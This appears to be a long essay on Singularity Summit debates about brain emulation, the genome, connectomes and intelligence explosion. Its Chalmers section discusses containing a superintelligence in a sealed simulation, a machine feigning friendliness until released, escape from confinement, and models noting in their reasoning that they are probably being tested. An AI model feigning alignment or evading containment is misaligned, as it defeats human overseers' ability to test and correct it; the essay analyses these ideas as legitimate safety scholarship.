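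Some of the fields that Horgan described as stalled have since advanced. In 2022 a fusion experiment released more energy than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, and in 2023 regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease. Both advances followed decades of disappointment, so they don't closely fit Kurzweil's exponential curves either. Treatment for mental illness, the field closest to the subject of the debate, has changed least.

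Kurzweil's reply also left open whether neuroscience was an information science in the sense he needed. Its data were certainly growing, but Horgan reported that neuroscientists still had no unifying theory to make sense of their findings, even though the Society for Neuroscience had grown from 500 members in 1970 to almost 40,000. Eric Kandel, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on memory, told him that nobody had "the foggiest notion" how a brain makes a conscious mind.

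Horgan's deeper objection was that the 10^16 estimate counts spikes although no one knows the neural code, the rules by which the brain turns spikes into perceptions, memories and decisions. In the 1930s the British physiologist Edgar Adrian found that a sensory neuron fires faster as the stimulus gets stronger, so the message might be the number of spikes, but their timing might matter too. Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, Horgan's update of his article eight years later, compares the sequences 010101 and 100011, where each 1 is a spike. Both have three spikes, so a cell that only counts them would receive the same message twice, while a cell sensitive to timing would receive two different messages. In six time slots, counting can distinguish seven messages, from no spikes to six, which is about 2.8 bits of information, while timing can distinguish 64, or 6 bits.

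The neuroscientist Christof Koch told Horgan that there might be no universal code, because brains seem to invent new ones as they need them. Koch and the surgeon Itzhak Fried had studied epileptic patients with electrodes in their brains and found single neurons that responded to pictures of particular people, such as Bill Clinton.

Horgan's objection is much stronger against reverse-engineering the brain, which requires understanding the neural code, than against emulating it. A printer can reprint a book in a language he can't read, provided he knows that the letters matter and the grain of the paper doesn't. Similarly, people could emulate a brain without cracking the neural code, but they would have to know which of its features must be copied and whether, for example, timing is one of them.

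Horgan's best-known illustration comes from the neurobiologist Steven Rose, who imagined a "cerebroscope" that records everything in his brain as he watches a red bus come down the street. Rose argued that the recording could not reveal what he was feeling, because his response drew on his whole history, including a day in childhood when a bus nearly ran him over. This is a good argument against mind-reading but not against copying a brain. The fright affects Rose now only through the traces it left in him, and a complete copy would include those traces even if nobody could interpret them.

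At the debate, Horgan asked whether the neural code behind human reasoning would run on a different substrate. According to Grossman, Kurzweil replied that the key was amplifying intelligence, and that a machine with emotional intelligence that passed the Turing test would convince people it was conscious, though this was "not a philosophical demonstration". Kurzweil was honest about consciousness but did not answer the question about the code.

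In Zorpette's special report, IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), Koch and Giulio Tononi argued that consciousness depends on how much information a system holds as a single whole. A million-pixel camera can be in an enormous number of states, but each of its sensors works alone, so by their account it has no more experience than one sensor. They proposed testing a machine for consciousness by showing it a picture and asking for a concise description of what is going on. No program came close to passing in 2008. Chatbots now do this every day, but hardly anyone takes it as proof that they are conscious, so the test turned out to measure something other than consciousness.

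### What a single cell can do

The second debate closed the first day of the San Francisco summit, on 14 August 2010. Terry Sejnowski, who ran the computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute in California, thought that reverse-engineering the brain was within reach. Dennis Bray, a Cambridge biologist, had called his talk "What cells can do that robots can't". According to the fullest account, by a writer for SmartData Collective, Bray spent half an hour on the workings of one cell and what remains unknown about it. He then pointed out that the brain has 100 billion neurons, joined by connections that scientists barely understand, and asked how anyone could model a machine on that.

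Bray had long studied how the bacterium *E. coli* finds food, and this research shows what he meant by a cell's abilities. The bacterium swims in a straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off in a random new direction. Proteins on its surface bind food molecules, and the more they bind, the less they stimulate an enzyme inside the cell. That enzyme activates a messenger protein that makes the cell tumble, so when food is increasing the bacterium keeps going. Other enzymes slowly reset the sensitivity of the surface proteins, so the cell responds to changes over the last few seconds and not to the absolute amount of food. Although it has no nerve cells, the bacterium in effect stores one number and subtracts it from another.

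A neuron has the same kind of chemistry and much more of it, and its branches also process signals on their way to the cell body. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London found that an artificial neural network needed five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from a rat's cortex. The 10^16 estimate includes little of a neuron's computation beyond adding up its inputs.

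Bray's point can be put in numbers. Kurzweil estimated that copying a particular person's brain would take about 10^19 operations a second, assuming each spike at a synapse takes a thousand calculations. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, presented a technical roadmap for whole brain emulation at the 2009 summit. The version he had published with Bostrom in 2008 includes higher estimates than Kurzweil's. The last column below shows how long each extra layer of detail would delay the 10^16 machine.

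| What the simulation includes | Operations per second | Delay at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|
| One operation per spike at each synapse | 10^16 | none |
| A thousand calculations per spike (Kurzweil, for uploading) | 10^19 | 10 years |
| Electrical activity along every branch (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^22 | 20 years |
| The concentrations of chemicals in each part of the cell (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^25 | 30 years |

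Kurzweil has a good answer to Bray on the hardware. A billionfold mistake delays his forecast by thirty years, or seventy-five if a doubling takes two and a half years, but the forecast still comes true eventually. Bray's argument is stronger on what to put into the computer, because a faster machine does not supply an equation that biologists haven't worked out.

In reply, Sejnowski showed a simulation of a synapse releasing its chemical transmitter, set to the music from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and said he was going one step at a time. He argued that even incomplete models were useful because they show scientists what is missing and should be looked for. The history of his field supports him. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley wrote equations for the nerve impulse that assumed tiny gates in the cell's membrane, which nobody had seen. The equations worked, and biologists later found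 the gates. But they did not record the current through a single gate until 1976, or see the structure of one of the main types until 1998. Better computers could hardly have shortened that wait, because the slow part was the laboratory work.

Bray set out his position in print the following year in *Brain vs. Machine* (Bray, 2011). He thought it "fatuous" to represent a synapse, which contains hundreds of kinds of protein, with a single line of code. He believed that science was "still in the dark ages" about reproducing a working human brain, and that without something like development and learning any network would be "just another electric doll". Yet he expected machines to match people within a decade at any specified intellectual task, apart from awareness. He saw no contradiction, because engineers rarely solve a problem the way biology did. The SmartData Collective writer had made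 the same point about flight, which succeeded once inventors stopped imitating birds.

### From the genome to a million lines of code

Kurzweil's own contribution to the 2010 summit started a much louder argument. In *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, Ganapati reported for Wired that Kurzweil thought about a million lines of code might be enough to simulate the human brain, and that Sejnowski agreed. Kurzweil reasoned from the size of the genome, which has three billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and so takes two bits. The total is six billion bits, or 750 million bytes, which he rounded up to 800 million. Much of this is repetition, and he thought lossless compression would reduce it to 50 million bytes. About half of that concerns the brain, and at 25 bytes per line, those 25 million bytes make a million lines.

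The compression step is wrong as stated. The best lossless DNA compression programs reduce the human genome from 2 bits per letter to about 1.6, or some 600 million bytes. Still, Kurzweil's figure is a fair guess at how much of the genome has a function. Researchers at Oxford estimated in 2014 that natural selection was preserving about 8% of it, or around 60 million bytes.

P. Z. Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, objected to the first step. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, a post full of insults, he denied that the genome contains the brain's design. He said it holds a set of molecular tools and the conditions for using them, and the brain emerges as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. In Freethought Blogs' *The genome is not a computer program* (2008), he had argued that the genome was more like a badly organised archive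 of parts. His example in the later post was RHEB, a protein 184 amino acids long that Kurzweil's method would, he said, reduce to about 12 bytes. (About 100 would be fairer, since protein-coding genes hardly compress.) Nobody could learn from those bytes that RHEB helps to regulate how cells grow. Biologists learned that by experiment, and they would have to do the same for every protein in the brain.

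Myers was answering a press report that was partly wrong. Kurzweil had said two decades, not one, and a later version of Wired's *Reverse engineering of human brain* (2010) gives the longer figure. In a reply quoted at length in Myers's *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), Kurzweil said he had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome. He said he had used the genome only to answer people who thought a brain would take trillions of lines of code. He added that the brain has many repeated parts, with a module of four types of neuron occurring about ten billion times in the cerebellum and another module occurring about a billion times in the cortex.

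Myers answered that measuring a seed does not put a limit on the complexity of what grows from it. Counting the transistors in an Intel processor does not show how hard it was to write Microsoft Word. The repeated neurons resemble one another, he said, but each is as individual as a snowflake, and the differences matter. He also complained that Kurzweil had never said how much of the brain scientists already understood.

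On the narrow question about information, Kurzweil was mostly right. A short program can print the first million digits of pi, and although the digits look complicated, they contain hardly more information than the program. The genome can limit the complexity of a newborn's brain in the same way, as long as you add the contributions of the egg cell's machinery, the womb and chance. The comparison with Word misses this, because Word has to be installed on a computer and nothing similar happens to an embryo.

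But the limit has little practical use. A short program can generate the digits of pi, but you must run it to see them, and you may never find the program from the digits alone. Running the genome means simulating the growth of a body, which Kurzweil agreed was not the plan. The limit also doesn't apply to an adult brain. Listing which of 100 billion neurons each of its 10^15 synapses connects to would take about 37 bits per synapse, or about 4.6 × 10^15 bytes in total. That is some 180 million times the 25 million bytes that Kurzweil allowed for the brain's share of the genome. Nearly all of that information must come from chance and experience. Kurzweil accepted this when he told Wired that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until somebody trained it.

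Myers predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to give a computer an unknown protein sequence and get back a complete description of its functions. He was right, but in late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold program largely solved one of the problems he had cited as unsolved, predicting how a protein folds. AlphaFold learned from proteins whose shapes were already known and didn't simulate the physics.

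### Brain maps and language models

Emulation requires a connectome, a map of every neuron in a brain and the synapses between them. Biologists published the first in 1986, for a worm with 302 neurons. In 2024 an international team called FlyWire published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. A year later the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. Researchers made all three maps by slicing dead tissue and photographing it with electron microscopes, not by using the scanners or tiny robots that Kurzweil expected.

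The maps have supported both sides of the 2010 debate. Researchers built a simple simulation from the fly's wiring, much cruder than Bray would have accepted, and stimulated its sugar-sensing neurons. It correctly predicted which other neurons make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed, so a good deal of behaviour does follow from the connections, as Sejnowski hoped. Work on the worm supports Bray. Its wiring has been public for forty years, but the worm is still hard to simulate faithfully because the map doesn't show how strong each synapse is or how chemicals drifting through the body change what the circuits do. The Human Brain Project, which set out in 2013 to simulate a human brain within a decade, ended in 2023 without doing so.

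Meanwhile, language models learned to converse, write software and prove new theorems, and nobody had to reverse-engineer a brain to build them. Their networks use little from neuroscience beyond the old idea of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. Bray's forecast for intellectual tasks was therefore sound, though a few years early, and his reason for it was also sound. Kurzweil was right that machines would advance quickly but mostly wrong about where their software would come from, so the slow progress of brain science is no longer a reason to doubt his date for human-level AI.

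These models are also relevant to the million lines. The programmer Andrej Karpathy published about 600 lines of Python that use standard software libraries to train a copy of a small 2019 language model with 124 million adjustable numbers. As Kurzweil said, a short recipe can produce something very complicated. But you could study the 600 lines for years without learning what text the trained model will produce, and Myers made a similar point about genomes.

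None of this addresses Horgan's question about consciousness. In 1998 Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that within 25 years scientists would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain. He lost the bet and gave Chalmers the wine in 2023. ChatGPT did unsettle Horgan that year, but about free will. According to Mind Matters' *Once a Supporter, Science Writer Airs Doubts About Free Will* (2023), it made him wonder whether he was just "ChatGPT-Me".

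Uploading remains far off. The largest complete map grew about 460-fold in the 38 years between the worm's and the fly's, doubling roughly every four years. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, so mapping it would take another eighty years at that pace. The current pace may be faster, because most of the progress is recent, mainly due to AI. Neural networks traced the fly's neurons in the images, and people then spent an estimated 33 person-years correcting the mistakes. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would need 20 million person-years of corrections. Kurzweil expected brain maps to show engineers how to build AI, but a human map now looks possible only if much better AI comes first.

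## 2009: Chalmers and Kurzweil on containing a superintelligence

If machines reach human level before anyone can copy a brain, the first superintelligence will not be a copy of a person, and people will need some other reason to trust it. At the 2009 summit in New York, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested creating such a machine inside a simulated world and studying it there before letting it into ours. Kurzweil objected that nobody could keep that world sealed.

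### "Simulation and the singularity"

KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) had announced the two men as the main speakers that July. Chalmers, then at the Australian National University, was known for his work on consciousness, but he recalls in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that he took up the idea of an intelligence explosion as a graduate student in Hofstadter's laboratory in the early 1990s and defended it in a discussion with Brooks on Australian television in 1996.

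Chalmers spoke on 3 October, the first day. The organisers had posted a video by November, and several audience members published notes within days. Khan (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009*, found the talk pretty funny and reports that Chalmers admitted to being an outsider. The New Atlantis's reporter thought most of the day dry but called this "far and away the best talk". He considered Chalmers's remarks on ethics "rather suspect".

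Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, gives the fullest outline of Chalmers's argument. Chalmers considered four ways to build a machine whose intelligence could keep growing. He said that programming one directly was "really hard", that learning was "still hard" and that brain emulation was "not extendible", meaning that a more accurate copy of a brain would not be more intelligent. He thought simulated evolution was the most promising. Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) describes the plan as filling a simulated environment with programs and selecting the smartest. He took human intelligence, which came about through evolution, as proof that the method could work.

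So far, learning has done much better than evolution. The language models of 2026 came from training a single network on human writing, not from breeding a population of programs.

### Three steps to superintelligence

Chalmers expanded the talk into a long paper, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He broke Good's argument into premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

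| Premise | What it claims | Time allowed | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | There will be AI, a machine at least as intelligent as an average person | Within centuries | The brain is a machine that people could emulate, and blind evolution produced it |
| Extension | If there is AI, there will be AI+, more intelligent than the cleverest person | Within decades | Engineers can improve the method that produced the AI |
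| Amplification | If there is AI+, there will be AI++, as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse | Within decades | Better designers build better designers |

Chalmers's case for human-level AI rests mainly on emulation. If the brain is a physical mechanism, people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The philosopher John Searle had long argued that such a simulation would not really understand anything. Chalmers disagreed, but he avoided the dispute by measuring intelligence only by what a system does. A machine that behaved like a superintelligence would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

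His second argument was that if evolution could produce intelligence without any foresight, people should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Nick Bostrom found a serious gap in this. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who wondered how easily it evolves would have to live on such a planet, so the fact that it evolved here doesn't show that it is easy. Octopus intelligence evolved separately from ours, which suggests that intelligence may not be so rare. Chalmers accepted in 2012 that the objection raised enough doubt to give evolution a secondary role in his argument.

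A blogger who heard Chalmers's talk understood him to expect the Singularity in centuries rather than decades (*David Chalmers*, 2009). In the paper, Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over half. He believed the main obstacle was software, so he distrusted forecasts that extended hardware trends, such as one Yudkowsky made in 1996. He thought Kurzweil's date depended instead on when people could emulate a whole brain, and he had the impression that most neuroscientists found such estimates too optimistic. Software has since advanced much faster than he expected.

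The extension premise requires a method that people can improve. Chalmers pointed out that the standard way of producing human-level intelligence fails this test, since having better sex does not produce genius babies. Emulation also fails, but programming, learning and evolution pass. Kurzweil returned to emulation in his closing remarks that evening. According to The New Atlantis, he said nobody was claiming that emulating a brain would be the final step, because the engineering would teach people how intelligence works. Chalmers also allows for this in his paper, so they disagreed less than it seemed.

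### What would stop it

Chalmers attached the phrase "absent defeaters" to every premise. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. It may be a circumstance, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy, or a matter of motive. People might lose interest, governments might forbid the work, or a superhuman machine might decide that building a successor was against its interests.

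The argument is still substantive with this condition, because not every obstacle counts as a defeater. For example, if no possible mind could be much cleverer than a human, the amplification premise would be false. Chalmers thought motives were the most likely defeaters. But when he asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the government might try to prevent such machines, they agreed it would not, because a foreign power would then probably build one first.

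### The proportionality thesis

The amplification premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true and people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and the sequence eventually passes any given level of intelligence.

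Chalmers recognised that returns might diminish, with a 10% gain leading to one of 5%, then 2.5% and so on. The effect is easy to calculate if intelligence is a single number and superintelligence means a hundredfold increase.

| Gain in each generation | Generations needed for a hundredfold increase | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 49 | None |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the generation) | About 6 × 10^19 | None |
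| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on (halving every time) | Never | 21% above the starting level |

In the second case there is no upper limit, but a hundredfold increase would take more generations than there have been seconds since the Big Bang. The computer scientist Toby Walsh made the same point as the last row, with slightly different numbers, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He thought most AI systems so far had shown diminishing returns.

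Chalmers gave several reasons to expect machines to surpass human intelligence. He saw no reason for evolution to have stopped just short of the highest possible intelligence. A clever designer also need not improve a machine in small steps, and may see a quite different design and jump to it. Finally, small differences in ability seem to have large effects. He compared Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance.

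The time this takes depends on how long each generation lasts. If every generation takes a year, the 49 generations in the first row take 49 years. If the first takes a year and each later one works 10% faster than the one before, the 49 take just under eleven years, and the whole infinite sequence takes eleven. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves the general rule for feedback loops of this kind. Growth becomes infinite in a finite time only if the lengths of the generations add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Even very fast growth per generation produces no singularity if the generations don't shorten quickly enough. Chalmers acknowledged that physical limits would stop any real process before infinity, but his argument needed only a large increase.

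Chalmers also showed that the argument works without treating intelligence as a single quantity. It requires only that some ability, such as programming, helps a system create other systems that are better at it, and that other abilities we care about improve along with it. He found this link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. This version fits the evidence from 2026 better, because METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic covered well-specified tasks, not intelligence in general.

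### Constraints on an AI's values

Chalmers divided safety measures into internal constraints, which limit a machine's makeup and goals, and external constraints, which limit its relations with people.

One internal constraint is to build a machine with no goals of its own that only answers questions or follows instructions. Chalmers thought this was a useful first step but unstable, because somebody would eventually build a machine with goals. Another constraint is to base AI on human brains, through emulation or enhancement. The result would share our faults, but we understand those faults well. This would also give people a way to survive as part of the new world.

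With other kinds of AI, designers would have to supply the values, and Chalmers thought that omitting a value could be as dangerous as getting one wrong. He wrote that if a very powerful machine valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, we could not expect humans to survive in the long run. He regarded Yudkowsky's provably Friendly AI as an ideal to aim for but not a likely route. He suggested making the first machines strongly averse to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next.

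This discussion assumes that a machine with any level of intelligence can have any goals, a position Chalmers traced to David Hume. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, an intelligence explosion would also be a moral explosion. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain. Relying on Kant here would be unwise, because the consequences would be enormous if he were wrong.

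Simulated evolution, the method Chalmers had backed in New York, gives designers little control over values. He conceded in the paper that creatures selected for reproducing are not especially likely to defer to another species. According to Popular Science, he proposed adjusting the simulated world to favour pro-human traits and drive the others to extinction. That would reward friendly behaviour, which is not necessarily the same as friendly values, so the method relies heavily on the external constraint.

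### The sealed world and Kurzweil's objection

Chalmers called his ideal the "leakproof singularity". According to Wood, the rules Chalmers gave in New York were to create AI in simulated worlds, allow no external input, go slowly and provide no "red pills", which let people leave the simulated world in the film *The Matrix*. The machines would be free to act within their own world but could not act directly on ours. Wood also quotes him as saying that "the key to controllable singularity is preventing information from leaking in". A machine that knows nothing about its makers has little information it could use to influence them.

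Ronald Bailey, who attended the summit, gives the only full account of Kurzweil's reply, in Reason's *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?* Kurzweil said that a leakproof singularity was impossible. He argued that people would have to look inside the AI's world to find out whether it was friendly, and that a mind so much smarter than ours would necessarily become aware of them. It could then pretend to be friendly until they let it out. The New Atlantis's live blog of Kurzweil's closing remarks doesn't mention this objection, so he may have made it at another point in the weekend.

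Kurzweil's claim that looking in necessarily reveals the observer is too strong. Someone who studies a recording of a simulation after it has finished has sent nothing into it. But the recording still affects the person who watches it, and the decision whether to release the machine depends on what that person sees. His point about pretending is harder to answer, because it would hold even if the seal were perfect. A friendly machine and a hostile one that expected to gain from seeming friendly would behave alike throughout the test. Telling them apart would require understanding how they worked, not just watching them more closely.

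In the paper, Chalmers conceded that a truly leakproof singularity is "impossible, or at least pointless", because a machine that has no effect on us is of no use to us, and even observing it lets it affect us. He added that a superintelligence that wanted to leave would almost certainly succeed. He may have made a similar point in New York, since a reader who commented on Wood's post three days after the talk thought it had been "pretty much Chalmers' point". But Wood's own summary presents the sealed world as the safest route.

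Chalmers still thought the idea worth using, though imperfect. Machines at or slightly above human level would be much easier to contain than a superintelligence, and studying them in a virtual world would almost certainly be safer than giving them bodies in ours. The simulation's hardware would also limit how far they could improve themselves, which he didn't consider a drawback. If the simulation ran their minds separately from its physics, as computer games often do, they would look inside their heads, find no brains and probably conclude that mind and matter were separate substances.

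Another reader of Wood's post, Martin Budden, found it repugnant to cage an intelligence and to terminate the undesirable ones. He also thought the scheme would backfire, because a mind that grew up in a sealed world would see people as jailers, while one that grew up in contact with them might regard them as rather dim parents and feel some affection for them. Chalmers's paper partly answers the moral objection. It says that switching off a simulation full of conscious beings would be a form of genocide, and suggests slowing it down instead while people work on other systems, but it doesn't answer the argument about jailers. Keeping human influence out also conflicts with the hope Hall and Goertzel had expressed in 2007 that machines would learn decency from people.

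AI companies have since taken the opposite approach to input. They train their models on human writing, which teaches the models a great deal about people, and then connect them to the internet. The companies do run many tests in closed computing environments, but models have sometimes written in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. That makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how a model will behave outside it, which was Kurzweil's worry.

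Chalmers saw four possible futures for humanity if the machines proved safe: extinction, isolation from the machines, life among them as inferiors, or integration with them. He favoured integration through uploading. To preserve a person's identity, he suggested replacing the brain with digital parts one neuron at a time while the person stayed awake. Popular Science's reporter asked why a superior mind would want to merge with "a warmongering, greedy, sex obsessed inferior intelligence like ourselves". One possible reason, according to Chalmers's paper, is that people might have designed the machines to value human enhancement, in which case integration depends on having got their values right beforehand.

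### The replies of 2012

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the paper, and Chalmers answered them in 2012. By his rough count, four commentators thought a singularity likely, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected it. Only three of those seven dealt with his arguments in detail.

One of the three, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, objected that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit, as in the last row of the table above. Chalmers replied that he had defined each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount, so the improvements in his argument couldn't keep shrinking. This defends the logic of the argument, but McDermott could still ask why anyone should expect such a series to exist. Chalmers's better reply was that speed might account for much of a machine's advantage even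 if intelligence levelled off. A being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in years would be far beyond us, even if its ideas were no better than theirs. Marcus Hutter, another speaker at the 2009 summit, devoted part of his commentary, *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), to the difference between an explosion of speed and one of intelligence. Chalmers agreed with him that the two are hard to distinguish.

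Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and logician, argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers can never create a machine that solves problems no ordinary computer can solve. Chalmers answered that superintelligence doesn't require such a machine, since mice and Einstein may both fall within the limits of ordinary computation, and nobody has shown that Einstein was near the top of that range.

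Other commentators proposed ways to keep people safe. Goertzel suggested building an "AI Nanny", a somewhat superhuman machine that would stop anyone from building others until people understood the risks. Chalmers thought the nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so a cleverer rival would probably exist by the time it was ready. Robin Hanson compared machines to a younger generation, which older people restrain with contracts and laws. Chalmers replied that the old have something to offer the young, but people might have nothing to offer a far more powerful machine, and he cited invaders' treatment of indigenous societies. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who analysed the sealed world in detail, wanted never to release the machine. Chalmers expected someone to build an unconfined one sooner or later, and thought it better for the first to be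 benign.

Chalmers especially liked an objection from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley, who applied Good's argument to teaching. If we could train a superteacher, the superteacher could train still better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this, because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the capacity of the human brain limits what any teacher can achieve. Supporters of Good's argument can reply that designers of machines can increase the brain's capacity as well as teach it, but they still have to show that the proportionality thesis is true of machines. Chalmers wrote that he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on that thesis, because he thought the prospects for a singularity might depend largely on it.

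### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He doubts the growth in intelligence that is supposed to follow. He defines the hypothesis as requiring intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

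He says the growth has to last, because many things grow explosively for a while. In 1960 a group of researchers fitted a curve to world population growth and found that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. That date passed last month, with a little over eight billion people alive.

Thorstad starts from the principle that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four further reasons for doubt. The first is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty new drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. He also cites an estimate that keeping Moore's law going took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

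He adds that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm can run infinitely fast and the rest can't be sped up, the whole algorithm runs only ten times faster. Physical limits are a related problem, since the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. He also argues that large increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in ability. The number of transistors on a leading chip grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

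He thinks Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person doesn't overcome these doubts. The example comes from the beginning of computing, when ideas were easiest to find, so it can't show that the same returns will continue over many generations. It also treats intelligence and the ability to design machines as the same thing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. These are good criticisms of the example, and Chalmers's argument would be better without it.

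The general case is less decisive, because progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, provided that the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad's own figure for Moore's law is an eighteenfold rise in research between 1971 and 2014. Chips went through about 21 doublings in that time, so each doubling took roughly 14% more work than the one before. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, each doubling would also have doubled their number or speed. With no increase in difficulty, if the first doubling had taken two years, the next would have taken one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and the whole infinite series would have fitted into four years. With the extra 14%, it would have taken about four years and eight months.

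No real process would go like that, because factories and power stations take time to build no matter how many researchers there are. Bottlenecks are therefore a better objection than the scarcity of ideas, but some of them would count as resource limits, which Chalmers had listed among his defeaters. Thorstad's arithmetic also allows a tenfold speed-up, which would fit ten years of progress into one.

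Part of his evidence on ability depends on the choice of scale. He cites work showing that computers' ratings at chess and Go rose linearly while the computing power behind them rose exponentially. But these ratings are logarithmic. An extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in ratings means an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers had warned in 2010 that his own argument could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic version of it.

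Thorstad invited his opponents to produce a plausible measure that grows exponentially. In 2025 METR offered one, the length of the software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a person. That length had doubled about every seven months for six years, or grown roughly 3.3-fold a year. The computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, so the returns were still less than proportionate, but the growth was exponential and in something people care about.

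The two philosophers also have different speeds in mind. Thorstad's main target is the kind of growth Bostrom modelled in *Superintelligence* (2014), where intelligence increases a thousandfold in under eighteen months. He points out that ordinary exponential growth is much slower, and that a quantity doubling every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. But Chalmers had allowed decades for each step after human-level AI, so twenty years would be fast enough for him. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar middle position, accepting that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but holding that self-improvement could still change AI capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

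Thorstad thinks that giving up the hypothesis weakens the case that AI threatens humanity's survival. If machines improve slowly, rivals and governments have time to react, and anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to show how machines without godlike powers could cause one. If such machines are also a long way off, later generations will be richer and better informed and can deal with them. AI's rapid improvement since he wrote has weakened this last argument most, but fast progress alone doesn't answer the others.

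In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an Into AI Safety interview recorded in October 2025, Thorstad discussed why defenders of the singularity hypothesis fall back on weaker versions when challenged. That is a fair complaint about people who first predicted a takeoff lasting days. Chalmers's version was weaker from the start, but it still needs the proportionality thesis to hold for dozens of generations, which nobody has shown.

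## 2010: the panel on general intelligence and the founders of DeepMind

Chalmers's argument assumes that a more intelligent machine is also better at designing machines. That is easier to believe if intelligence is one general ability than if it is a collection of separate skills that improve one at a time. Four speakers at the San Francisco summit discussed this question in August 2010, in the panel "Narrow and General Intelligence". They were the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby, Goertzel, Yudkowsky and Legg, a New Zealander who had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. MIRI's page has an audio recording of the panel but no transcript. The positions below are the ones the four set out elsewhere in those years, and they may have put things differently on stage.

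### One ability or many

Tooby, who founded evolutionary psychology with Leda Cosmides, thought that nearly all natural intelligence was specialised. In *The Great Pivot*, Tooby (2009) argued that AI had taken a wrong turn by assuming that the best ways of reasoning work on any subject. Evolution instead produces shortcuts that work only in a small part of the world that matters for survival. For example, the slightly different views from two eyes reveal how far away an object is, and a baby nursing at your mother's breast is your brother or sister. A general reasoner would have to find such rules among endless possibilities.

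He therefore proposed building many "artificial idiot savants" and connecting them, and expected all-purpose AI to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future. Tooby (2015) went further in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, claiming that any program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others. When Tooby was once halfway up a cliff in the Sierra Nevada, his terror of falling made it harder to reach safety.

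People who do well on one kind of mental test, though, tend to do well on the rest, and psychologists call whatever lies behind this general intelligence. At a conference in 2006, the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman asked Tooby what he made of it. "To heck if I know!" Tooby replied. The pattern doesn't refute his view, because a brain made of many separate programs could still work better overall if, for example, its nerve cells were healthier.

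Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from evolution. He wrote in his essays of the time that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but people can do both, and they went to the Moon although none of their ancestors had needed a spacecraft. He defined intelligence as the ability to reach difficult goals in many unrelated fields without using too many resources. Since a human brain is built much like a chimpanzee's, he thought a few changes must have made the difference.

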